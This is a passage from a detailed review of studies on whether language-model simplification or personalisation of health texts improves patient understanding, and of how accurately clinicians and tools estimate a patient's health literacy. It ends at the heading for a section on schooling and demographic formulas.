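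With the standard letter, participants fully stated 38.5% of these facts and missed 34.8%. With GPT-4's letter, they fully stated 45.7% and missed 24.3%. Most of the gain was in facts about medicines, where the share fully stated rose from 50.8% to 66.9%, and practical matters such as appointments, where it rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. The change for lifestyle advice was small and not statistically significant (39.7% to 42.6%). Participants who read GPT-4's letter still missed 37.3% of the facts about preventing complications. Many of those facts require the reader to connect a symptom to an action, such as recognizing that trembling may mean low blood sugar and needs treatment, and shorter sentences don't make that connection for them.

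GPT-4 omitted 5 of the 72 facts from its letters, and the main analysis excluded those facts for both versions. This favours the model, although the pattern was the same when the researchers included them. The actors were also healthy, and nearly two thirds of those whose education is known had a university degree.

Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, ran two studies in Turin with an invented letter about chronic lung disease. In one, 341 adults recruited through social media answered questions worth up to 5 points. The median score was 2 with the original letter and 4 with GPT-4's version. In the other, 791 medical and nursing students took a test worth up to 6 points, and the median score was 3 with the original and 4 with GPT-4's version. Both gains remained after adjustment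 for education, health literacy and other characteristics. Only the question about follow-up appointments showed no difference in either study, probably because both letters stated the appointments clearly.

Neither study was randomised. A computer assigned people by whether their age was odd or even. This is less worrying than letting people choose, since a 43-year-old is unlikely to differ much from a 44-year-old, but it is predictable, and the group with GPT-4's letter included more people with a healthcare background. In the first study, about a quarter of participants never completed the test. The GPT-4 group's advantage would have disappeared if everyone missing from it had scored 0 and everyone missing from the other group had scored 5, but that is an extreme assumption, and the two groups lost almost identical shares of people. A more serious weakness is that nobody had validated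 the test and the people who marked the open answers knew which letter each participant had read.

The most recent study of this kind is randomised and covers more types of document. Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, gave 576 patients at a hospital in Mainz one of five medical documents, either as the doctor had written it or as ChatGPT had simplified it. Readers of the simplified versions answered 82.2% of the questions correctly, against 62.2% for the originals. The difference was larger for MRI reports (80.3% against 53.7%) but wasn't statistically significant for pathology reports. Only 439 people finished the questions, about 44 for each version of each document, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference on any one document.

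### Models compared with human writers

The results are much less favourable when a model's text is compared with text that a person wrote for the public. In a randomised Croatian trial published in November 2026, 133 patients with breast cancer that had not spread read summaries about exercise and psychological support. Half read Croatian plain-language summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and half read versions by ChatGPT-4o. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in comprehension, trust or intention to follow the advice, though the comprehension results varied between the two topics. An analysis that the researchers added after the trial supported the conclusion that the two kinds of summary were equivalent for comprehension.

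The study did not find that ChatGPT writes better summaries than Cochrane's authors. This is not evidence against simplification, because every patient got a simplified text.

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) found that readers understood GPT-4's summaries less well than human-written ones. The researchers took 50 biomedical abstracts that had human-written summaries and had GPT-4 write six more for each, under different instructions, such as to aim for simplicity, accuracy or everything at once. On Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, 150 people without medical training each read up to 20 summaries. They rated each summary and answered three multiple-choice questions about the purpose, methods and results of the research it described.

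GPT-4's summaries scored as easier to read than human-written ones on three readability formulas, and readers rated the two about equally. But readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. The paper shows the size of this gap only in a chart. Oddly, the summaries GPT-4 wrote when told most explicitly to be simple were rated the least simple, which suggests that the instructions made little difference.

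This finding is tentative. Another language model, Llama 3, wrote the comprehension questions, and the methods section doesn't state which text it used. If it used the human-written summaries, the questions would favour them. The main comparison included all 1,346 complete responses, although only 459 passed the researchers' checks on attention and timing. The timing check kept only the middle half of responses, so it would have excluded many careful readers too. According to the discussion section, people recalled more from the human-written summaries, but the paper's results show no significant difference in recall.

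Even if the gap is real, it is compatible with Google's result, because Guo and colleagues never tested readers on the original abstracts. GPT-4's summaries could be far easier to understand than the abstracts but still harder than a good human writer's.

### Why the results differ

The table gives the scores from the trials that compared an original text with a simplified version. The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

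| Study | Original text | Score with original | Score with simplified text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac and colleagues | Patient information, grade 14 | 9.1 of 14 | 9.0 of 14 (grade 8) |
| Guidroz and colleagues | Articles, contracts, news and literature | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| Holderried and colleagues | Discharge letters | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Discharge notes | 1.9 of 4 | 3.1 of 4 |
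| Stephan and colleagues | Five types of medical document | 62.2% | 82.2% |
| Bert and colleagues, general public | Discharge letter | 2 of 5 (median) | 4 of 5 (median) |
| Bert and colleagues, students | Discharge letter | 3 of 6 (median) | 4 of 6 (median) |

The difficulty of the original explains part of the pattern. In Google's trial, gains tended to be larger on questions that few readers of the original got right. Some of that would happen by chance, because a question that scores unusually low in one group will tend to score higher in the next. But with about 130 readers per subject in each arm, chance alone would rarely move a question by more than about ten points, let alone 38. The Turin studies also fit this explanation. The same letter is harder for someone without medical training, and in the general-public study the adjusted gain was 1.67 points for people without a healthcare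 background and 0.46 for people with one.

But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Contracts and leases are notoriously hard to read, yet the gain on legal texts in Google's trial was only 3.5 points.

The kind of rewriting seems to matter at least as much. Mac and colleagues lowered the formula's grade by six years, but understanding did not change. In Turin, the original letter for the general public scored 49.9 on Gulpease, an Italian readability formula on which higher scores mean easier text, and GPT-4's version scored 48.6. The new letter was very slightly harder by the formula, yet the median score on the questions doubled. GPT-4's instructions had asked for clearer organisation and explicit explanations as well as simpler language, and Gulpease doesn't measure organisation or explanation.

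In the German discharge letters, explaining what the drugs were for probably helped readers. The standard letter listed the patient's drugs in a compact table, while GPT-4's letter named them in sentences and added their purpose, for instance that metformin and empagliflozin help control blood sugar. Participants' understanding also improved most for medicines. In Guo and colleagues' study, people who thought a summary gave them useful background information tended to answer more questions correctly. But the human-written summaries in that study were both the shortest and the best understood, so longer texts don't always help.

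No trial has tested the effect of explanation alone. The models changed vocabulary, order, length and explanation all at once, so when a trial showed a gain, it is unclear which change caused it. The cleanest test would repeat the Australian design with an added version that keeps the grade 14 wording but briefly explains each unfamiliar term. The evidence so far suggests that a readability score is a poor measure to optimise by itself, which is a problem for training methods that reward a model for reaching a target grade.

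The results also depend on how researchers chose the simplified texts. Stephan and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify each document ten times, checked all ten versions against a list of the original's content, and showed patients one that was complete. The Duke team picked the prompt that gave the most readable and comprehensive notes. People who paste a letter into a chatbot at home get whatever the model writes first, including any omissions or factual errors. The Turin letters are closer to this, because the researchers used GPT-4's text unedited.

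The models in these trials date from 2023 and 2024. Current models may well explain better and leave out less, which would probably increase the gains when the original text is hard to read. It is less clear that better models would change the Australian result, which concerns how shorter words and sentences affect readers, whoever writes them.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Several studies of simplified text don't test what readers know. In *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised online experiments with 1,000 Korean adults. Half had at least mild insomnia symptoms and half smoked at least five cigarettes a day. They read about an app for treating their condition, either in the manufacturer's words or in a version simplified by GPT-4o. Before and after reading, they rated how well they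 understood the treatment on a scale from 0 to 4.

For the insomnia app, readers' average rating of their own understanding rose from 1.29 to 1.61 with GPT-4o's text and from 1.34 to 1.38 with the manufacturer's. For the smoking app, it rose from 1.30 to 1.55 with GPT-4o's text and from 1.32 to 1.35 with the manufacturer's. Readers also found the new texts easier and clearer, but still rated their understanding below the middle of the scale. There was no knowledge test, so it is unclear whether they had learned more or only felt that they had. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because GPT-4o's versions had clearer paragraphs and highlighted key points, while participants saw the manufacturer's text as unformatted paragraphs.

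*ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* also relied on ratings. Thirteen assessors, eleven of them laypeople, found ChatGPT-4o's summaries more readable than the human-written ones. When they were unhappy with the amount of detail, they mostly found ChatGPT's summaries too superficial. Ratings like these help show whether people will want to read a text, but they are weak evidence of whether people will understand it.

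Studies that collected both ratings and test scores show that the two can differ considerably. In Google's trial, readers of simplified texts were significantly more confident in their answers in five of the six subject areas, including areas where the gain in correct answers was small. Across all areas, their confidence rose by 0.24 on a scale from −2 to 2. In Guo and colleagues' study, readers rated the two kinds of summary about equally but understood the human-written ones better. Readers who rated a summary well above average for accuracy or simplicity also tended to score a few percentage points higher on the questions, but the link was too weak to show which kind of summary worked better.

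Ratings and scores sometimes agree. In Turin, GPT-4's letter improved both, and in the Australian trial neither changed. But a rating alone doesn't show whether the two agree, and a mismatch matters most when readers are overconfident. A patient who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to call the ward to ask about a dose, as a confused patient might.

### Results for readers with low health literacy

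Simplification is mainly meant for people with low health literacy, but few trials report separate results for them. The Australian trial by Mac and colleagues does. Participants answered four questions about an invented medicine label, and those with more than one wrong answer were classed as having low health literacy. This group was 28.2% of the sample, or roughly 150 to 170 people for each version of the text. After adjustment, they scored about 2.1 points lower on the 14 questions than people with high health literacy, and the grade 8 version did not narrow the gap. Only 9.4% of participants were classed as having inadequate health literacy on a one-question self-rating, so relying on that question alone would have missed most of the people who struggled with the label.

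The Duke study reports the opposite result. Patients who rated their own health knowledge as low gained more from GPT-4's notes than other patients did. In a further, preliminary analysis that adjusted for other factors linked to health literacy, Black patients scored 0.63 points lower than white patients on the original notes and 0.22 points lower on GPT-4's versions. Part of this narrowing may come from the test, which had only four questions. The average score with the new notes was 3.1, so patients who did well on the originals had little room to improve. Patients without a degree also dropped out at a high rate, so the study probably lost many of the readers most important to its question.

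The Turin studies measured health literacy with a six-question self-report. In the general-public study, people with sufficient health literacy scored higher whichever letter they read, but Bert and colleagues don't report how much readers at each literacy level gained from GPT-4's version. Google's trial and the German and Korean studies give no results by health literacy, and their participants were not typical of people who struggle with reading. In Google's sample, 86% were very or extremely confident in their English, and three quarters of Guo and colleagues' crowd workers had at least a bachelor's degree.

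All of these trials gave everyone in a group the same text, whereas *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) and *ReLay* (2026) studied summaries for particular kinds of reader. Most of the evidence on how a single simplified version affects readers with low health literacy comes from the Australian and Duke studies. Their results are compatible if these readers need explanations and a clearer order more than shorter words. But this explanation remains a plausible guess, because the two studies also used different illnesses, tests and ways of deciding who had low health literacy.

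## Is text matched to each reader better than one plain version for everyone?

Universal precautions means giving everyone the same plain-language text, while universal tailoring means matching the language to each patient's health literacy, which requires several versions. Writing several versions of a leaflet used to be expensive, but a language model can produce ten for almost the same cost as one. Still, matching can work better than a single plain version only if the best version differs from reader to reader and the system can tell those readers apart.

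### When matching can pay

Education researchers faced the same problem when schools began sorting students into types such as "visual" and "verbal" learners. In *Learning Styles*, Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) described the experiment that could justify this practice. Researchers would sort students by type, randomly assign students of each type to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. Sorting is justified only if the best method for one type is not the best for another, a pattern statisticians call a crossover interaction.

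Plain text can help readers with low health literacy more than other readers without giving any reason to match text to each reader. Suppose that readers with low health literacy answer 5 of 10 questions correctly after a technical leaflet and 8 after a plain one, while readers with high health literacy answer 9 correctly after either. Nobody does better with the technical leaflet, so everyone might as well get the plain one. Matching could help only if the skilled readers did worse with the plain leaflet, for instance by scoring 8 instead of 9.

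Pashler and colleagues found virtually no evidence that students with different learning styles learn best from different teaching methods, and several of the few adequate experiments contradicted the idea. They accepted, however, that what a student already knows affects which teaching suits them. Matching a health text to a reader's knowledge is therefore more plausible than matching a lesson to a "visual learner". It still needs evidence, and one large trial, the Australian Readability Study, provides none. Texts written at four school grade levels produced nearly identical scores, so matching readers to a grade would have gained nothing.

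### The case for one plain version

The official argument for universal precautions is mostly that nobody knows who is struggling with health information at a given moment. Even people who usually manage well can find it hard when they are tired, sick, anxious or overwhelmed. Brach's *Health Literacy Universal Precautions Toolkit, 3rd Edition* compares the policy to blood safety, where staff take the same precautions with every patient.

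The toolkit also relies on the claim that everyone appreciates clear information. Trials can test this claim, and the evidence on comprehension seems to support it. Ayre, Bonner and colleagues (2019), in *Randomized trial of planning tools to reduce unhealthy snacking*, cite several reviews in which simpler materials helped people with low health literacy without making things worse for anyone else. This is the weaker pattern, in which the benefit may vary between readers but does not reverse, and it favours one plain version.

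Under universal precautions, staff are supposed to check that each patient has understood, as well as use plain wording. Checking takes time, and many clinics don't manage it. Hadden and Kripalani cite US findings from 2017 in which only 70% of patients reported always getting instructions that were easy to understand, and 29% reported that staff had asked them to explain the instructions back. Some specialists think screening patients for low health literacy contradicts the policy, which is meant to avoid sorting people. Others reply that clinics can't give everyone intensive help and need to know who should get it.

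Hadden and Kripalani propose giving every patient plain language and giving extra help, such as a pharmacist going through their medicines, to those whom a short screening flags. In response to the concern that screening embarrasses patients, they note that the embarrassment arose in studies using test-like assessments, and that patients have not objected to a few respectful questions. They also cite a study of patients with diabetes in which doctors who learned their patients' screening results used more of the recommended techniques, but the patients became no more confident about managing their illness.

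If the screening misses a patient who struggles, this compromise still gives them the plain text, and they lose only the extra help. Matching text to each reader would give the same patient the complex text.

### The case for matching

The largest study in favour of matching is *Precision communication* (Schillinger, Duran and colleagues, 2021). It analysed 237,126 messages that 4,331 patients with diabetes and more than a thousand primary care doctors sent each other through the website of Kaiser Permanente, a health system in northern California.

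The patients hadn't taken a literacy test, so the researchers estimated literacy from the patients' own messages. Two experts rated the messages of 512 patients, and the researchers trained a classifier to reproduce the ratings from nine features of the language, including the variety of words and how well sentences connected. It classified 36% of patients as having low literacy. A second classifier labelled each doctor's messages to a given patient as complex or plain, based on experts' judgements of how easily a struggling reader would follow them. A doctor and patient counted as matched if the doctor wrote plainly to a low-literacy patient or in complex language to a high-literacy one. By this definition, 53% of the pairs matched.

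Patients also answered a survey question about how often, in the past 12 months, their doctors or other providers had "explained things in a way [they] could understand". Schillinger and colleagues counted "never" and "sometimes" as poor understanding. Among low-literacy patients, those with a mismatched doctor had 1.39 times the odds of reporting poor understanding, after adjustment for age, sex, race, education and other illnesses. Overall, 13.7% of this group reported poor understanding, so the odds ratio corresponds to roughly 15% of mismatched patients and 12% of matched ones. The result is only just significant (confidence interval 1.003 to 1.91).

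This figure is weak evidence for matching over universal precautions, because low-literacy patients get plain language under either policy. The policies differ only in what high-literacy patients receive. High-literacy patients who received plain messages had 1.12 times the odds of poor understanding, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 1.46) easily includes no effect.

The stronger evidence for tailoring comes from how each doctor wrote to different patients. The team took the 420 doctors who had at least two patients in each literacy group and worked out two shares for each doctor: the share of low-literacy patients who got plain messages (p) and the share of high-literacy patients who did (q). A doctor who follows universal precautions perfectly has p = 1 and q = 1, and a perfect tailor has p = 1 and q = 0. The researchers then measured how far each doctor was from these ideals, on a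 scale from 0 to 2. Their method amounts to the following:

distance from universal precautions = √(2 × [(1 − p)² + (1 − q)²])

distance from universal tailoring = √(2 × [(1 − p)² + q²])

In the paper's example, an imaginary doctor writes plainly to 5 of 6 low-literacy patients and 7 of 10 high-literacy patients, so p = 0.83 and q = 0.70. This doctor is closer to universal precautions (a distance of 0.49) than to universal tailoring (1.02). More of the real doctors also resembled universal precautions than universal tailoring. The most common pattern, which matched neither, was to write in complex language to high-literacy patients and inconsistently to the others.

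Patients were more likely to report poor understanding when their doctors were further from universal tailoring, which means matching language to each patient's literacy. The odds rose by a factor of 1.19 (confidence interval 1.04 to 1.37) for each unit of distance, apparently one standard deviation. Distance from universal precautions, which means writing plainly to everyone, had no significant link with understanding. Patients seemed to do best when their doctor matched language to them and also came close to universal tailoring overall. Low-literacy patients did about as well as matched high-literacy patients if their doctor wrote plainly to them and was among the quarter of doctors closest to universal tailoring.

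That last result is rather puzzling if wording is what matters, because a low-literacy patient who already gets plain messages shouldn't benefit when the doctor writes in more complex language to somebody else. A more natural explanation is that doctors who adjust their writing also pay closer attention to their patients in other ways. Schillinger and colleagues think that tailoring reflects this attentiveness, and they acknowledge that matched language may simply be a sign of a doctor's experience or a long relationship with the patient. A chatbot that switches between two vocabularies would not have those advantages.

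Patients answered the survey in 2005 and 2006, but the messages date from 2006 to 2015, so nearly all of them were written too late to affect how patients rated their understanding. At best, the messages indicate how the same doctors had already been communicating. The survey question also covered all of a patient's providers, mostly in face-to-face visits, and patients tend to overestimate their understanding.

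The classifiers made mistakes too, particularly the one for doctors' messages. Given one set of messages that experts called complex and one they called plain, it would tell which was which about three times in four. Random errors like these usually hide real differences more than they create false ones, so the true benefit of plain messages for low-literacy patients could be larger than the study suggests. But the design can't show that matching helps, and Schillinger and colleagues call for studies that change how doctors write.

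### Two snacking trials

A team at the University of Sydney has run two randomised trials that come close to the experiment Pashler and colleagues described. Both tested online tools for cutting down on unhealthy snacks. The standard tool had instructions to write a plan in as much detail as possible, including the situations in which people would use it. The plain tool used simple words and pictures and led people through the task. They picked three situations from a list, such as being bored, chose the one they most wanted to change, and then picked a response, such as eating a piece of fruit. They also rated how hard the plan would be out of 10, and the tool advised anyone who rated it 7 or more to pick something easier.

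In the 2019 trial, Ayre and colleagues randomly assigned 440 adults to one of these tools or to a fact sheet, and 373 reported their snacking a month later. Overall, the groups did about equally well. But people who scored two points below average on the Newest Vital Sign, a six-question test based on an ice cream label, ate 8 fewer servings a week with the plain tool than with the standard one. People who scored two points above average ate 6 more with the plain tool. This interaction was statistically significant, and matching can outperform a single version only if there is a crossover like this.

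People's written responses suggest a reason. When they had to write their own plan, a third of those who probably had low health literacy produced none, compared with 13% of those with adequate health literacy, so the lists removed an obstacle for the low-literacy group. But nearly half of the people with adequate health literacy came up with a solution that was not on the plain tool's list, such as keeping healthy snacks ready, so the lists may have limited them.

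In the larger follow-up, *Effects of health literacy, screening, and participant choice on action plans*, Ayre, Cvejic and colleagues (2020) randomised 1,769 people who were overweight or had type 2 diabetes to get a tool at random, choose one themselves, or be given one based on their Newest Vital Sign score. About a third of participants didn't complete the follow-up survey.

The comparison of the two tools uses the 398 people in the random group who completed it. For people one standard deviation (two points) below the average test score, the plain tool led to 10.0 fewer servings a week than the standard tool. For people one standard deviation above, the standard tool did better by 3.0 servings, but this difference was not significant (the confidence interval runs from 6.3 servings in the plain tool's favour to 12.2 in the standard tool's). The interaction between tool and test score was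 just short of significant (p = 0.054).

A few extreme answers strongly affected the results. One person's reported snacking changed by 430.5 servings a week, or about 61 a day. At 600 kilojoules a serving, that would be roughly four times an adult's daily energy needs, although Ayre and colleagues classed such answers as plausible. When they removed eight influential answers, the interaction became significant (p = 0.025) but smaller. The crossover is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, supported by two trials with results in the same direction, but the loss for skilled readers is its least certain part.

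Whether people got a tool by screening, choice or chance made no significant difference to their snacking. Choice sorted people poorly. About two thirds picked the plain tool, and their test scores were almost the same as those of people who picked the standard one. The tools' names, "basic" and "advanced", may have swayed them. Screening beat choice by 1.8 servings a week, but the gap wasn't significant and shrank to 0.5 without the extreme answers. Ayre and colleagues conclude that making the plain tool the default may be more practical than matching.

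These trials measured self-reported snacking, not comprehension, and the tools differed in the task as well as the wording. Skilled readers may do worse with a list of ready-made plans than with a blank box for writing their own, but they would not necessarily learn less from a plainly worded leaflet.

### How accurate the sorting has to be

This illustration, which is not a result of the trial, uses the 2020 figures to work out when matching would do better than one plain version. Suppose half the readers score one standard deviation below average and half score one standard deviation above. With the plain tool, low scorers avoid 10 more servings per week than with the standard tool, and high scorers avoid 3 fewer. The figures below are average servings avoided per week, compared with giving everyone the standard tool.

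If everyone gets the plain tool, the average gain is (10 − 3) / 2 = 3.5 servings. If a system sorts everyone perfectly, the low scorers gain 10 and the high scorers lose nothing, so the average is 5. If it sorts 70% of each group correctly, 70% of the low scorers gain 10 and 30% of the high scorers lose 3, so the average is (7 − 0.9) / 2 = 3.05. That is worse than giving everyone the plain tool. In general, with equal numbers of low and high scorers, sorting wins only if its accuracy exceeds

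B / (B + C)

where B is the low scorers' gain from the plain version and C is the high scorers' loss. With the 2020 figures, this is 10 / 13, or about 77%.

| Figures used | B | C | Plain for all | Perfect sorting | 70% accurate sorting | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 trial | 10 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.05 | 77% |
| 2020 trial, eight extreme answers removed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 79% |
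| 2020 trial, if high scorers lose nothing | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | Sorting never wins |
| 2019 trial | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1.9 | 57% |

The answer depends heavily on C, which the trials estimate least reliably. With the 2019 figures, even mediocre sorting of readers would beat giving everyone the plain tool. If the true difference in the 2020 trial is zero rather than the 3 servings measured, perfect sorting would only match the plain tool, and any sorting errors would make the results worse.

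The accuracy a system needs also depends on the mix of readers. If 80% of them were low scorers, as might happen in a clinic in a poor area, the system would need to be 93% accurate, based on the 2020 figures. The plain version already suits most people there, so a system could improve on it for only a few readers and could wrongly take it away from many who need it.

Giving a low scorer the standard tool is also a worse mistake than giving a high scorer the plain tool, because the first wastes 10 servings and the second wastes 3. A system that can estimate how likely its guess is to be right should therefore give the standard tool only when it is more than 77% sure that the person is a high scorer, and the plain tool otherwise. A chatbot that guesses literacy from a few typed messages may seldom be that sure.

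The arithmetic can also be checked against the 2020 trial. Random allocation gives half of each group the plain tool, for an average gain of 1.75 servings, so perfect sorting should beat it by 3.25. In the trial, reported snacking fell by 3.0 servings with screening and by 2.3 with random allocation, a gap of only 0.7. But people's snack counts varied so widely that the margin of error on this gap is about 4.6 servings either way, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit of the predicted size.

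### What plain text costs informed readers

The central dispute is whether skilled readers lose anything from plain text. August and colleagues studied this using text alone, in three online studies with 199, 191 and 203 US participants, most of whom had no research background. Each person read three summaries of scientific papers that had been popular on Reddit, on topics from public policy to nanotechnology. One summary used sentences from the paper, one was written for a college-educated adult, and one was the plainest. A science writer wrote the simplified versions for the first study, GPT-3 for the second and GPT-3.5 for the third.

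In the first study, readers who had never heard of the topic rated the plainest summary about 1.5 points easier to read, on a five-point scale, than the paper's own sentences. They also rated it more interesting. Readers who knew the topic well rated all the versions about the same. The second study had similar results. By these ratings, the plainest version was better for newcomers and no worse for anyone else, so there was again no crossover.

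The readers most familiar with a topic opened less of the plainest summaries. Each summary had five sections that readers had to click to see, including the paper's aims, findings and limitations. These readers skipped more sections of the plainest summary than of the most complex one, about 0.7 more in the first study and 0.9 more in the second. Across all readers and studies, the limitations section accounted for 25% of skipped sections, more than any other and slightly above the 20% expected by chance. Someone who knows a little about a treatment and skips the limitations may trust the findings too much.

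The evidence about informed readers is thin. In the first study, only 26 of 597 ratings came from people who put themselves in the top two familiarity categories. In the second, 54 ratings came from people who claimed to have written research papers on the topic, a claim nobody made in the first. The second study had looser entry requirements, and the researchers removed more people for technical problems or admitted cheating. Some of these supposed experts may have clicked through carelessly, which would also explain the sections they never opened.

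In the third study, August and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to explain every detail in the original sentences. The plainest summaries then kept about 98% of the original's facts, compared with 48% in the science writer's version and 42% in GPT-3's. But they averaged about 1,000 words, twice the length of the original extracts, and helped only the least familiar readers, by about 0.4 points. This time, moderately familiar readers were the ones who skipped more, and they skipped most in the middle version.

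A plain version that leaves out half the facts deprives informed readers of information, while one that explains everything may be too long for them. Either problem could justify a separate version for people who know the topic. But knowing a topic is different from having high health literacy. A nurse may know little about nanotechnology, and someone who struggles with most health texts may know a great deal about their own diabetes. The studies also measured ratings and clicks and did not test understanding.

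### Matching what the reader wants to know

A text can also match a reader's questions instead of their reading level. In *ReLay*, 50 US adults without medical training each read expert-written summaries of three Cochrane reviews of medical evidence. For three other reviews, they first asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and the model then wrote a summary that took account of the conversation. They answered comprehension questions about each summary.

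Participants scored an average of 9.83 out of 12 with the personalized summaries and 9.03 with the experts' versions. Twenty-seven did better with the personalized summaries and 13 did worse. In a few of the larger declines, the conversation had drifted from the research findings. The gains didn't vary significantly with education, health literacy or familiarity with the topic, so there was no sign that particular kinds of reader needed personalization. But the sample was too small to settle this, and too capable, since every participant answered the numeracy question correctly.

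The study also doesn't show that personalization caused the gain. Participants always read the experts' summaries first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the model's. The personalized summaries were shorter, averaging 285 words against 398, and a conversation with a chatbot gives people extra information regardless of which summary they read next. A fairer comparison would have included a second group that had the same chatbot conversation and then read a model-written summary that ignored it.

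Hwang and Lee (2026) compared two chatbots in a pilot trial with 45 dialysis patients at three South Korean hospitals. Both used GPT-4o and the same medical sources, but one also used the patient's own clinical data. After four weeks, patients with the personalized chatbot reported fewer unmet needs for information about medicines and diet than those with the general one (an average of 2.93 against 3.86 on a five-point scale). The personalized group did not differ significantly from patients who had no chatbot, and with 14 people per group the estimates are very uncertain. Still, this kind of matching has a clear rationale, because the foods that one dialysis patient must avoid may be fine for another. It adapts the facts to the patient's condition and doesn't require guessing how well they read.

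Personalization can also make a text less reliable. In a separate experiment without readers, *ReLay* had five models write summaries with and without a participant's survey profile in the prompt, then checked the explanations the models added against passages from the medical literature. With GPT-5.2, the passages supported 64% of the added claims when the prompt had no profile, 51% when it listed the person's characteristics, and 49% when it gave the same information as a first-person life story. The supported share fell for all five models with either kind of profile. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, since the check used only five passages per claim, but this would also apply to the summaries written without profiles.

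The profiles helped GPT-5.2 choose what to explain more than they helped it match each person's reading level. With a profile, its summaries covered 56% of the questions participants had asked about the research, up from 43% without one. The researchers also estimated a suitable school grade for each person from the websites they normally read. The summaries missed that grade by an average of 4.0 grades without a profile and 3.6 with one.

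The researchers also had GPT-5.2 judge whether each summary introduced or reinforced biased ideas about protected groups, and checked its judgements against those of medical annotators. They found no such bias in the summaries by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Biased summaries came mostly from smaller open models that had been given the life story. Qwen3-4B had the highest rate, with bias in 6.5% of the summaries it wrote from the life story. It produced no biased summaries when given the characteristics as a list, so the way a prompt describes a person may matter as well as the information it contains.

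## How is a reader's literacy guessed, and how often is the guess wrong?

Matching a text to a reader requires an estimate of the reader's health literacy, but most patients have never taken a health literacy test. Hospital records seldom include standard measurements either, according to *A Dataset and Resources for Identifying Patient Health Literacy Information*. So clinicians and software guess from a patient's manner, schooling, age, race or writing. As a rough guide, the 2020 snacking trial suggests that a system should give the harder version only to readers who are more than 77% likely to be skilled.

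### Clinicians' impressions

In a survey of 402 US paediatricians, 76% of the trainees and 53% of the senior doctors thought they could correctly identify people with low health literacy (Griffeth, Sharif and colleagues, 2022, *Health Literacy Perceptions and Knowledge in Pediatric Continuity Practices*).

The evidence doesn't support them. Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt (2020), in *The Agreement between Patients’ and Healthcare Professionals’ Assessment of Patients’ Health Literacy*, found seven studies that compared clinicians' ratings with patients' own scores. In six of them, clinicians rated 22% to 58% of patients too high and 5% to 29% too low. (The ranges mix different calculations, since at least one study counted overestimates only among patients with inadequate scores.)

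In the Belgian study, doctors rated 90% of their patients as having adequate literacy, while just over 60% scored adequate on a questionnaire. Rating and score matched for about six patients in ten, but assigning the labels at random in those proportions would produce a match about 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.03, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The one study of nurses had a kappa of 0.09. The exception was a US study with a kappa of 0.43, in which doctors judged 41% of patients to have inadequate literacy and 35% had it according to a reading test.

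Clinicians can also guess too low. In *A cross-sectional analysis of health literacy*, family doctors rated 39.0% of patients lower than the patients rated themselves and 22.9% higher. The low ratings were more pronounced for men, older people and people with several chronic diseases. Some of the gap may come from patients who overrate themselves.

Whether doctors overestimate or underestimate how many patients have limited health literacy also depends on the test used for comparison. In *Feasibility and Diagnostic Accuracy of Brief Health Literacy and Numeracy Screening Instruments*, Carpenter, Kaphingst and colleagues tested 435 patients in a St. Louis emergency department and asked doctors for their impression of most of them. The doctors thought 35% had limited health literacy, compared with 23.9% on a short form of TOFHLA, the reading comprehension test, and 64.8% on the Newest Vital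 Sign.

Whichever way the doctors erred, their opinions added little information. If the short TOFHLA is taken as correct, a patient has a 24% chance of having limited health literacy before the doctor's opinion is considered. With the accuracy Carpenter and colleagues measured, that chance rises to 35% if the doctor suspects a problem and falls to 18% if the doctor doesn't. The doctors caught only about half of the patients with limited literacy.

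Asking patients directly may work better. A patient who described their own reading ability as "poor" had about an 84% chance of limited health literacy, though this estimate is very uncertain and the true figure could be as low as 39%. But the question misses patients who won't admit to a problem. In *Patients' shame and attitudes toward discussing the results of literacy screening* (2007), 47.6% of people reading at or below a third-grade level admitted feeling ashamed or embarrassed about it, compared with 6.5% of those at a seventh- or eighth-grade level.

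Impressions also fail partly because patients who are ashamed hide their difficulties. Most of the physicians interviewed for *Greek medical professionals approaches and understanding of health literacy* admitted that they had misjudged patients' literacy, usually by overestimating it, and one said that many people are very good at hiding whether they understand. The Taiwanese experts convened by Tsai and colleagues wanted health workers to know that "you can't tell who has low health literacy by looking".

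### Does the error differ by race?

Kelly and Haidet (2007), in *Physician overestimation of patient literacy*, had 12 doctors at a veterans' hospital in Houston rate the literacy of 100 patients, who also took REALM, the word-pronunciation test. The doctors overestimated the literacy of 54% of African American patients, 11% of white patients and 36% of the others. Test scores did not differ significantly by race, so the doctors seem to have misjudged African American patients in particular.

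Part of the gap could also arise if doctors assumed that every patient reads well, because they would then overestimate exactly the patients who read poorly. This would require a racial difference in reading ability, but with only 100 patients, even a fairly large difference could fall short of statistical significance.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. In a US study of 277 parents of children with asthma, most of them African American, 90.6% scored adequate on TOFHLA, but doctors rated only 64.3% as adequate. The doctors were also more likely to rate white parents as adequate. Black patients interviewed for *Perspectives of Black Patients on Racism Within Emergency Care* felt that clinicians had prejudged them as having low health literacy. Race probably affects clinicians' guesses, but the direction differs across these studies and may depend on whether the clinic treats veterans or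 children.

### Schooling and demographic formulas

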